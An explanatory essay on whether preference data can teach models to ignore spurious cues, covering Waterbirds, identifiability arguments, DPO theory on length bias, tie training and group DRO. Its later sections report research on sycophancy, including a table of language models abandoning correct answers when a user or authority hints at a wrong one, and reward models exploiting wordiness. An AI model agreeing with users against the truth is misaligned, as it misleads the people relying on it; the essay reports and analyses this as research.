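# Can human preference data teach a model to ignore spurious cues?

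## What does it mean for training data not to teach an invariance?

A machine-learning model learns whatever predicts the right answer in its training examples, even if it has nothing to do with why the answer is right. A photograph's background may predict which animal is in it, and the length of a chatbot's reply may predict whether people liked it. Researchers usually call such a pattern a spurious correlation or a shortcut. A model that relies on one does well until the pattern fails. One broad remedy, group-robust training, sorts the examples into groups and tries to improve the model's performance on the group where it does worst. Another, newer proposal uses preference data, records of which of two outputs a person judged better, to teach the model what to ignore.

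The standard small example is Waterbirds, an image set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study the problem (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to classify a bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how Sagawa's team cropped birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenes from another, with oceans and natural lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. In the training images, about 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background, while in the validation and test images each kind is split evenly between the two. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) gives the training counts. The last column shows how a rule would do if it looked only at the background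 and answered "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |

The rule gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right (95.0%) without using any of the bird's pixels. It gets every image wrong in two of the four groups, and its overall accuracy would drop to 50% on the evenly split test images.

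A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in training but should not affect the answer, such as the background in the table. A core feature is one that makes the answer right, such as the shape of the bill. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and cue. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, which is zero for the background-only rule.

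A model is invariant to a cue if its output stays the same when the cue changes and the core features do not. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) writes this as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of cue values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been with the cue set to z and everything else unchanged. For example, a model that is invariant to background must give the same answer for a gull over a lake and the same gull in a bamboo forest. The definition compares two versions of one input, but an ordinary dataset contains only one of them, so nobody can check invariance directly on such data.

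Real networks do better than the background-only rule, but by less than their average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, by minimizing the average loss over the training set. It classified every training image correctly, including the 240 exceptions. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had apparently fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that generalized from them. When the team stopped training after a few passes through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background-only rule would give.

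Nothing in the images makes the background spurious. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that someone might want to classify birds by habitat. The background would then be the core feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. The model is trained on images and labels, neither of which specifies what makes a waterbird a waterbird. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to judge which associations are spurious for a particular use.

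### Why more of the same data does not settle it

One could object that Waterbirds does show which cue to use, because the bird agrees with the label every time (apart from some wrong labels, which LaBonte and colleagues mention) and the background agrees only 95% of the time. A larger dataset might well help in practice too, since 560 waterbirds on land are harder to memorize than 56. So perhaps a learner needs only enough data and a tendency to rely on the strongest predictor.

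That habit rests on an assumption about the world that is often false. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports mutual information, which is how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. On RAVDESS, a set of recordings of acted emotions, surface features of the video were about as informative as the facial expressions that should determine the answer. On MM-IMDb, where the task is to name a film's genre, some features of appearance and setting were more informative than several of the core features.

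Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that the difficulty goes deeper than the choice of a habit. Their example has two features and a label, each with two possible values. Think of handwritten digits, 0 or 1, in red or green ink, where one ink colour goes with each label. Suppose a very large collection has these proportions:

| Which features agree with the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
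| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the examples and colour in 85%. Two accounts of where the examples came from fit these figures equally well. In the first, shape determines the label, with 25% noise, and always will. Colour agrees with the label for incidental reasons, 80% of the time in one half of the collection and 90% in the other, which averages to 85%. In the second, colour determines the label, with 15% noise, and shape agrees incidentally, 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, which averages to 75%. Under both accounts, the two features both agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of all examples, and the shares for the other three combinations of agreement and disagreement are also identical. A million more examples would give more precise estimates of these four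 shares but would not show which account is correct.

The most accurate rule for the pooled data is to predict the label from colour, which is right 85% of the time. Whether colour determines the label or is only incidental affects the rule's accuracy only when conditions change. If colour determines the label, the rule stays 85% accurate whatever happens to shape, but if colour is incidental and agrees with the label only 10% of the time in a new setting, accuracy falls to 10%.

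Lin and colleagues ran almost exactly this test, with a program assigning the colours and labels. They built one set of digits with colour as the core feature and another with shape as the core feature. In testing, the incidental feature agreed with the label 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 80.1% when colour was core and 14.5% when shape was. EIIL, a method that tries to infer from the pooled data which conditions each example came from, scored 17.8% when colour was core and 67.2% when shape was. It has a built-in bias that suits only one of the two datasets. The paper also proves that, for any distribution of inputs and labels in which the spurious features play a part, a different division into core and spurious features generates the same distribution.

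*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this quantitatively. On inputs where shape and colour disagree, the right answer follows shape on one account and colour on the other. Each answer a classifier gives is therefore right on exactly one account, so its accuracies on the two accounts, measured on the same inputs, add up to 100%, and one of them is at most 50%. This holds for every classifier, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on.

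The example also shows that ignoring a cue can lower accuracy. If shape is the core feature, a model that uses only shape scores 75% on fresh data from the old conditions, ten points below the model that uses colour. Alavi notes that this loss occurs whenever the core feature is noisy, because the cue then carries real information about the label. Someone who picks models by their average accuracy on held-out data of the same kind will therefore reject the model that correctly ignores the cue.

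### Where the missing information can come from

So the instruction has to come from something other than more input-label pairs. One source is group labels, which record each image's background. Whoever writes them has already decided that the background should be ignored, and methods such as group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss, then act on that decision. Writing these labels requires knowing the cue in advance. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), they are rarely available in practice, and making them by hand soon becomes infeasible as datasets grow.

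Recording a spurious cue in the training data is not quite enough to teach a model to ignore it. Veitch and colleagues look for statistical conditions that an invariant model's predictions must satisfy on ordinary data, so that training can enforce those conditions instead of the invariance itself. The right condition depends on what causes what. When a reviewer's star rating shapes the text of a film review, a model's predictions of the rating should be independent of the film's genre among reviews with the same rating. When the text of a product review affects how many readers vote it helpful, and some common cause links the votes to the review's sentiment, the model's predictions should be independent of sentiment across all reviews. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and choosing between them requires knowing how the data arose.

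Another source is data from several environments, meaning batches collected under different conditions. In the digit example, knowing which half of the collection each example came from is enough. If shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both halves, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, shape is the stable feature. Invariant risk minimization is a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Given the half each example came from, it scored 66.4% and 84.7% on the two sets of digits. No method without that information did well on both.

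The environments must differ in how the cue behaves, however. Ten hospitals whose scanners all stamp the same mark on the scans of sick patients are no better than one hospital for learning to ignore the mark. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by a quantity γ, roughly how far the average value of the cue shifts between environments when the core features are held fixed. At γ = 0, the core features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. Above zero, and provided the shifts expose every spurious direction, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/γ² in the setting they analyse, so halving γ quadruples the data needed. A few varied environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. They also construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a modest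 sample but, if a certain problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm could.

When the environments are not known, other information about the examples can be used to infer them. Lin and colleagues trained a model to detect smiling in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using a training set in which smiling was correlated with gender. Their method divided the data into environments using other annotations of the photographs, such as "young" or "eyeglasses", without access to gender. With one such annotation, the worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for invariant risk minimization with the true division by gender. For this approach to work, the relation between the core features and the label must not change with the extra information. The information must also allow,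 for every spurious feature, some division of the data in which that feature's relation to the label varies, because otherwise the method cannot distinguish it from a core feature.

Edits supply the information more directly. Someone changes the background, keeps the label, and adds the new version to the training set, which shows the invariance by example. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, describe how this can go wrong. Suppose a model should predict whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer likes the product. An editor gets a review with a positive tone, assumes a sincere fan wrote it, and writes a negative version. But the author might have been a sarcastic reviewer who disliked the product and would have written in a neutral tone if he had liked it. The editor never produces the neutral version, so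 the model can still treat neutral reviews differently. The argument is theoretical, uses a constructed example, and applies to both human editors and programs. Mouli and colleagues suggest prompting editors with all the likely readings of a text.

In each case, a person decides what should not matter and conveys that decision to the model through a column in a table or a rule for editing images. Preference learning is a more direct way to convey such decisions, and developers already use it for language models.

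### How a model learns from preferences

To collect preference data, developers show a person a prompt and two responses and record which response the person prefers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a common description of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

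$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers train it on strict comparisons, pairs in which the judge marked one response as better, by minimizing

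$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here y<sub>w</sub> is the winning response, y<sub>l</sub> is the losing one, and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The loss is small when winning responses score much higher than losing ones. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

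Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model's own probabilities can serve as the scores. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) for the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the version from before preference training. The score is then β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), up to a term that is the same for both responses and so cancels. Putting it into the loss above gives

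$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are zero and each response in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of winning. Each training step then makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, with the largest updates on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

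None of these formulas includes the judge's reason for preferring a reply. If the winning reply was both more accurate and longer, either difference can lower the loss. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simplified language model whose scores are weighted sums of features, DPO is a form of classification, namely logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The digit table can therefore also describe comparisons, with "more accurate" in place of shape and "longer" in place of colour. In 21.25% of the pairs, the winner is then the longer and less accurate reply. These percentages could come from judges who care about accuracy, in a collection where the winners also tend to be long, or from judges who simply like length.

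For the same simplified model, Moya and colleagues split the error after a change of conditions into a part that shrinks with more comparisons and a part that does not. So ordinary preference data have the same problem as ordinary labels.

A judge can add a verdict on a pair that the ordinary data would seldom contain, such as two equally accurate replies of very different length. If the judge finds neither better, the pair is a tie. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, are among those who add such ties to the training data. This approach assumes, as Moya, Semendinger and colleagues state openly, that people's preferences don't change when only the spurious features do. A judge who likes long replies for their length will teach the model to favor length too.

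The question about human comparisons therefore has three parts: whether preferences can teach a model to ignore a cue, how many it takes, and whether the model also learns to ignore cues they don't target. Much of the evidence on the first part comes from experiments in which a program or a language model made the edits or declared the ties. These experiments can show that a training method works when it gets correct instructions, but not whether people would give them. The number of preferences matters because a few targeted judgements have to compete with thousands of ordinary comparisons that reward the cue. A model that has learned to ignore the background may also still rely on another cue, such as a photographer's watermark, that nobody thought to mention.

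## When does preference data itself teach a spurious cue?

In the earlier example of paired replies, accuracy is the core feature and length is the spurious cue. Moya and colleagues calculate how much weight training on ordinary comparisons gives to length. They use a simplified language model called a log-linear policy, whose scores are weighted sums of features.

The result depends on two statistics of the training pairs. The mean difference, μ, is the average amount by which the winning reply exceeds the losing one in each feature. The second-moment matrix, Σ, has the average squared difference in each feature on its diagonal and the average product of the two differences off the diagonal. This average product is positive when the more accurate reply in a pair tends to be longer.

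### The weights at the end of training

For a single pair, a DPO training step moves the weights toward the features in which the winner leads, in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives to the loser. If the winner's score is ahead by z, that probability is 1 − σ(z), which is close to 1/2 − z/4 while z is small. Averaging over all pairs gives the slope of the loss:

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta$$

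Here θ̃ is the difference between the model's weights and the reference model's. The μ term pulls the weights toward whatever winners have more of, and the Σ term pushes back as the weights grow. They balance when

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Moya and colleagues call the range where this straight-line approximation works the local regime. The approximation's error is less than 0.02 for score gaps up to 1 and less than 0.12 for gaps up to 2.

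With one core feature (c) and one cue (s), the weight on the cue comes out as

$$\beta\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

Preference data can teach a model to rely on a spurious cue such as length in two ways. Winners may be longer than losers on average (μ<sub>s</sub> ≠ 0), which the paper calls mean spurious bias. Or length may correlate with accuracy across the pairs (Σ<sub>cs</sub> ≠ 0), which it calls correlation leakage. Theorem 4.1 states that if either holds, the cue "generically" gets a nonzero weight, even with unlimited data.

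The minus sign in the formula is easy to overlook. In this example, Σ has ones on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, and winners lead by 0.10 in accuracy. The table gives the weights multiplied by β for three leads in length.

| Winners' lead in accuracy | Winners' lead in length | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.238 | −0.095 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.181 | 0.048 |

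If winners are no longer than losers, the weight on length is negative. Accurate replies tend to be long in these data, so winners should be somewhat longer just because they are more accurate. If they aren't, length must count against a reply once accuracy is held fixed. A positive correlation between length and accuracy, taken alone, therefore teaches the model to penalize long replies, the opposite of the usual complaint about chatbots. The model still relies on length, so it will make errors if the correlation changes.

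When winners lead by 0.04 in length, the two routes cancel and the model ignores length completely.

### Why the cancellation is not a coincidence

A lead of exactly 0.04 looks like a freak case, but one natural kind of judge produces it every time. Suppose judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and care only about accuracy, so that each extra unit of accuracy adds w to a reply's score. Write d<sub>c</sub> and d<sub>s</sub> for the differences in accuracy and length between the two replies, before anyone has judged them. The first reply wins with probability σ(w·d<sub>c</sub>). For small gaps, the winner's average lead in any feature is then w/2 times the average product of that feature's difference with d<sub>c</sub>:

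$$\mu_c \approx \tfrac{w}{2}\,\Sigma_{cc}, \qquad \mu_s \approx \tfrac{w}{2}\,\Sigma_{cs}$$

When we put these into the formula for the cue's weight, the numerator is Σ<sub>cc</sub>Σ<sub>cs</sub> − Σ<sub>cs</sub>Σ<sub>cc</sub> = 0. With w = 0.20, winners lead by 0.10 in accuracy and 0.04 in length, as in the table. They are longer only by the amount their accuracy predicts, so length gives the model no further information about who won.

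The argument doesn't depend much on the approximation. With unlimited data, the full DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and they are equal when the model puts a weight of w on accuracy and zero on length. If the features are Gaussian, as in the paper's linear experiments, even the approximate formula gives the cue zero weight for any judging rule that depends only on the core score, including one where the more accurate reply always wins.

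A footnote in the paper's appendix defines "generically" in the theorem as outside a set of problem instances with measure zero, and the proof allows for exact cancellation. If μ and Σ were drawn independently at random, they would almost never fall in this exceptional set. But the judges' rule determines μ from Σ, and every dataset labelled by judges of the kind just described falls in the set, provided that the model receives the core features exactly.

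The paper's assumptions come close to describing such judges, since its true preference model gives the spurious features zero weight. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the team's blog post about the work, claims in a reply to a reader that ordinary training will put weight on how good a response looks "even if your preference data perfectly matches the actual goodness of responses". That doesn't follow for a linear model with the core features among its inputs. Such a model gives the cue a lasting weight only if the cue carries information about the label that the model's core features lack.

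### How a cue comes to carry extra information

Preference data teaches a spurious cue most simply when the judges themselves respond to that cue. In some of Moya and colleagues' linear experiments, the program that stands in for the judge weights both spurious and core features. A model trained on its choices learns to do the same, which is correct if the model's task is to predict that judge.

A cue can also help when the model observes the core feature with noise. Moya and colleagues simulate this in the later *Selective Tie Learning*. A program assigns labels from a hidden utility, never from the spurious features, and the model's core features are only noisy versions of that utility. In one setting, the cue tracks the utility directly, so it gives the model another measurement of it. In another, the cue's noise is correlated with the noise in the core features. The cue can then be useful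 even if it carries no information about quality, because it helps the model estimate the error in its core features and subtract it. This can produce the negative weight in the table even when judges don't care about length at all.

The neural-network experiment in Moya and colleagues' first paper works in a similar way. A program draws a hidden quality for each item and labels pairs by quality alone. The ten core features each equal the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so averaging them leaves an error of about 0.32. The listed settings also include a shortcut feature, apparently six times the quality plus noise of 0.15, which would give the quality to within about 0.025. A fixed random network mixes all the features before the trained network receives them. Any good predictor would rely on the shortcut. On a reversed-cue test, in which the shortcut points to the wrong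 answer, the trained network scored about 25%, and it did no better with 128,000 training pairs than with 2,000.

Sometimes the core features are all present in the data but hard to extract. For their language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues wrote a program that describes two hotels and asks which suits the user better. The program computes each hotel's true value from its price, distance, star rating and the amenities that matter to that user, and it always labels the more valuable hotel as the winner. It then sets the building's age, the size of the lobby, the number of employees and the street number so that they follow the true value almost perfectly. The model can therefore judge a hotel by one number, such as the size of its lobby, instead of reading several facts and combining them in a way that depends on the user.

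The team trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on 5,000 such pairs with DPO. The model chose the better hotel 92.3% of the time when the cues behaved as in training, 74.0% when they were unrelated to value, and 64.2% when they were reversed. The last figure is above 50%, so the model had also learned something about what makes a hotel good.

A spurious cue may also enter the data after the judging. If a team tidies up the winning replies before training, or discards short winners as low-effort, then formatting or length will predict the label, and training will reward that cue even if the judges' preferences were flawless.

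### Experiments where the labels ignore the cue

Three of the paper's simulations use labels that depend only on core features, yet the paper reports reliance on the cue in all three. These results look like counterexamples to the cancellation argument.

In the most direct test, Moya and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 program-generated pairs with five core and five spurious features, taking 15,000 small steps and repeating the experiment 30 times. The overall size of the spurious weights rose above the formula's prediction, then drifted downward but was still above it at the end. They attribute this to score gaps that had grown too large for the formula's local approximation to hold. That explains why the formula fails, but not why a spurious weight would persist, since the full loss is also minimized when the spurious weights are zero.

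Unfinished training is a more likely explanation. The weights all start at zero, so the first step follows μ alone, and it raises the weights on both accuracy and length because winners lead in both. In the two-feature example with ideal judges, the weight on length climbs to about 0.030 by the time the weight on accuracy reaches 0.124. It then falls back to zero as the growing weight on accuracy accounts for the same wins. This decline can be slow when the features correlate strongly. With the learning rate and β that the paper lists, 15,000 steps remove about 99% of the initial error in a direction where the average squared difference is 1, but only about 69% where it is 0.25. Sampling noise adds a little more to the measured size of the five weights, because that size can't be negative and so doesn't average out to zero.

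This also matters outside the simulation, because developers often stop preference training early. The hotel model, for example, made a single pass through its data. A model can therefore still rely on length when training ends, even if unlimited training on the same comparisons would have removed that reliance.

Another simulation is harder to explain. Its listed rule for labels uses only core features. The cue has a correlation of 0.75 with those features in training, and the correlation is reversed in the test. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy under the training conditions rose slightly, while accuracy on the reversed-cue test levelled off just below chance. By the cancellation argument, the two accuracies should have converged. The experiment caps the size of the weights, which can shift some weight from a core feature to a correlated cue, but in a two-feature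 version the shift is never large enough to push accuracy below chance. The published settings don't explain the result, so some other part of the set-up presumably gave the cue extra information about the labels.

The remaining case has five items and only three kinds of comparison. Whenever the second core feature differs between two items, the cue differs by the same amount, so the comparisons can determine only the sum of the two weights, which should be 0.1. Training from zero would set each weight to 0.05. More comparisons of the same three kinds would not separate the two weights, just as more coloured digits would not separate shape from colour. Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover this case because it requires Σ to be invertible, and here Σ is not.

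None of these experiments shows a cue keeping its weight after full training when the labels depend on core features that the model can use separately and exactly, so the theorem remains correct as stated. But a developer cannot tell from its two conditions, a difference in means or a correlation, whether a particular dataset will teach the cue. That depends on whether the winning responses' lead in length is larger or smaller than their accuracy predicts.

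### The error that more data does not remove

If a cue does get a lasting weight, the harm depends on what happens to the cue later. Moya and colleagues measure a model's error in deployment by how far it falls short of the best weights for those conditions. They split it in two:

$$\underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

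J<sub>Q</sub> is the average log-probability that a model gives to the right winner under the deployment conditions Q. The best weights for those conditions are θ<sub>Q</sub><sup>⋆</sup>, the weights that unlimited training data would give are θ<sub>train</sub>, and the weights from an actual training set of n pairs are θ̂. The shift part is the difference in J<sub>Q</sub> between θ<sub>Q</sub><sup>⋆</sup> and θ<sub>train</sub>, and the estimation part is the difference between θ<sub>train</sub> and θ̂. Theorem 5.3 bounds the estimation part by a quantity that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, apart from a small remainder due to regularization, so four times the data roughly halves this part of the bound. The shift part doesn't depend on n, so more comparisons of the same kind don't reduce it.

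Besides the local regime, the bound assumes that the features and weights are bounded and that the deployment pairs do not vary much more than the training pairs in directions where the training data are uninformative.

When the weights are small and the core feature behaves as before, a change in the cue changes the objective by half the cue's weight times the change in its average lead. In the table's case where length has a weight of 0.048, if winners go from being longer by 0.06 to being shorter by 0.06, the model's average score gap in favor of the right reply drops 27%, from 0.0210 to 0.0152. If the average lead stays at 0.06, relying on length does no harm. If it falls to zero, length no longer favors either reply on average, but it still varies from reply to reply and adds noise to the scores. This noise is one reason the hotel model lost accuracy even when the cues were merely irrelevant.

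The shift part is "irreducible" in the paper's terms, but it is zero when the judges are ideal and the core features are exact, because the weights learned in training remain the best ones as long as the judges keep to the same rule. When it isn't zero, it doesn't measure only reliance on the cue, because the best weights for the new conditions may themselves use the cue. For example, if short replies now tend to be better and accuracy is hard to measure, the ideal model for Q would give length a negative weight. A model that ignored length would do worse than this ideal model, and more training data would not close the gap.

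### Length and agreement in human judgements

All the labels so far came from programs. The best-known evidence on whether human comparisons carry the same cues dates from 2023. Singhal and colleagues found that much of the gain in reward from reinforcement learning on human feedback came from longer replies. Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes, and found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Moya and colleagues cite both studies as background to their theory. They also cite a 2023 study of length bias by Saito and colleagues, but its labels came from language models, so it provides little evidence about people.

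More recent work assumes the pattern. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that correlate with human preference labels and that reward models exploit to reach high scores.

Such a correlation can't show that judges prefer length itself. Longer replies may win because they contain more correct information, and a reply that agrees with the user may win because the user was right. Measuring a preference for length requires comparing replies of equal quality, or at least accounting for quality when estimating the effect. The sycophancy finding is stronger in this respect because the reply people preferred was wrong.

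Newer measurements mostly test models, so they provide only indirect evidence about judges. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models 3,096 questions with known answers, first plainly and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint came either from the user ("I think the answer might be...") or from an authority such as a Stanford professor. Even the newest model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was already old when the paper appeared. For four of the six models, the table shows how often a model that had answered correctly switched to the suggested wrong answer.

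| Model | User's hint, direct answer | User's hint, after reasoning | Authority's hint, direct answer | Authority's hint, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |

Every model gave in to some extent, but the rates don't directly show why. Judges may have rewarded agreement for its own sake. Or agreement may have been a good predictor of correctness in training, because users and professors are often right, and a model may fall back on agreement when a question is difficult for it.

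Two patterns in the results fit the explanation from difficulty. Feng and colleagues found higher rates on questions that the model had got wrong without any hint, where it presumably knew less, in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, hint and answering mode. Reasoning step by step before answering, which should help a model work out the right answer, lowered the rates in five of the six models but raised them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under both kinds of hint. These patterns don't rule out that judges also prefer agreement, since both causes could operate at once.

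### When judges really do prefer the cue

The two-feature example has the same ambiguity. Winning replies could lead by 0.10 in accuracy and 0.06 in length because judges slightly prefer longer replies. A judge who gives accuracy a weight of 0.181 and length a weight of 0.048 would produce exactly these leads, and DPO would recover those weights. One extra unit of length would then raise a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 51.2%.

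The figures could equally come from judges who don't care about length. Suppose they give true accuracy a weight of 0.3, but a third of the variance in the model's measure of accuracy is noise unrelated to length. Winners again lead by 0.10 in measured accuracy and 0.06 in length, and the model again learns weights of 0.181 and 0.048. The two groups of judges therefore can't be distinguished from the comparisons.

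If the model could measure accuracy exactly, its weight on length would fall to zero for judges who ignore length, even with no new comparisons. For judges who like length, the weight would remain because it reflects their actual preference. A more capable model trained on ordinary preference data should therefore lose some of its spurious habits but keep the ones its judges share.

For those shared habits, the designer decides what counts as spurious. Under Moya and colleagues' definition, a feature can influence annotators and still be spurious if, "by design", it should not determine what the model does. This is hard to reconcile with their formal assumption, which is stricter, that preferences don't change with the spurious features. A designer may have good reasons to overrule the annotators, who may have skimmed the replies or rewarded a confident tone that they would have distrusted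 if they had checked the facts. But some users want long explanations, and for them length is part of what makes a reply better.

A model that ignores length will also predict these judges' choices less accurately, just as ignoring colour reduced accuracy on the digits. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* described an extreme case in which people label replies by how good they look at a glance, and this correlates at 0.8 with how good they are. The model will then put nearly all its weight on superficial appearance, since nothing else predicts the labels as well. The reader proposed adding ties between replies that look equally good on closer inspection. The team agreed that this would reduce the weight on superficial appearance, but said the ties could not teach the model more than closer inspection reveals.

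A preference objective does not by itself stop a model from learning a spurious cue. The main alternatives to DPO are supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. Across 162 checkpoints trained on synthetic tasks, where a program planted a cue in 10% or 90% of the training data, the ranking of the three methods depended on the task. DPO and KTO tended to hold up better on mathematics, and supervised fine-tuning on questions about a supplied document. If the comparisons reward the same cue as the example answers, a developer who switches to them may therefore gain or lose robustness, depending on the task.

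## How do group-robust methods remove a known cue?

Group-robust methods use groups to get the missing information about the cue. For example, training that improves a bird classifier's accuracy on its worst group, such as waterbirds on land, should also make it rely less on the background.

The experiments below do not use human preference data. Waterbirds has group labels because a program assigned each background. CelebA's labels come with the dataset, and the task is now to recognize blond hair, with gender as the cue. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Its cue is negation words such as "never", which are common in the contradictions.

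### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Sagawa and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the loss on one example and P̂<sub>g</sub> is the set of training examples in group g. A model with a low loss in every group also has a low loss on any mixture of the groups, so it doesn't matter if waterbirds on land become common later. Broader versions of the idea guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data, and they can produce overly cautious models that prepare for implausible cases.

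An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa's team found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight q<sub>g</sub>, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, draw an example from it, and compute the loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
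3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network on the example as usual, but scale the update by the group's weight.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each and η is 0.1. The two majority groups have a loss of 0.1, and the two minority groups have a loss of 2. If the losses stayed the same while each group came up ten times, each minority group's weight would rise to about 0.43 and each majority group's would fall to about 0.07. In practice, the minority losses fall as the network learns from those examples, and the weights settle once the groups that still carry weight have equal losses. One pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

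A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. This nearly matched group DRO on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4%. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). A group's size doesn't show how hard the group is to learn. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a small example in which the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.

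### Why a large network has to be held back

Group DRO minimizes the highest training loss of any group, but a large network can bring the loss close to zero in every group by memorizing the exceptions. The objective then no longer favors a network that uses the bird over one that uses the background. To prevent this, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Separately, they tried stopping training after a few epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

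| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

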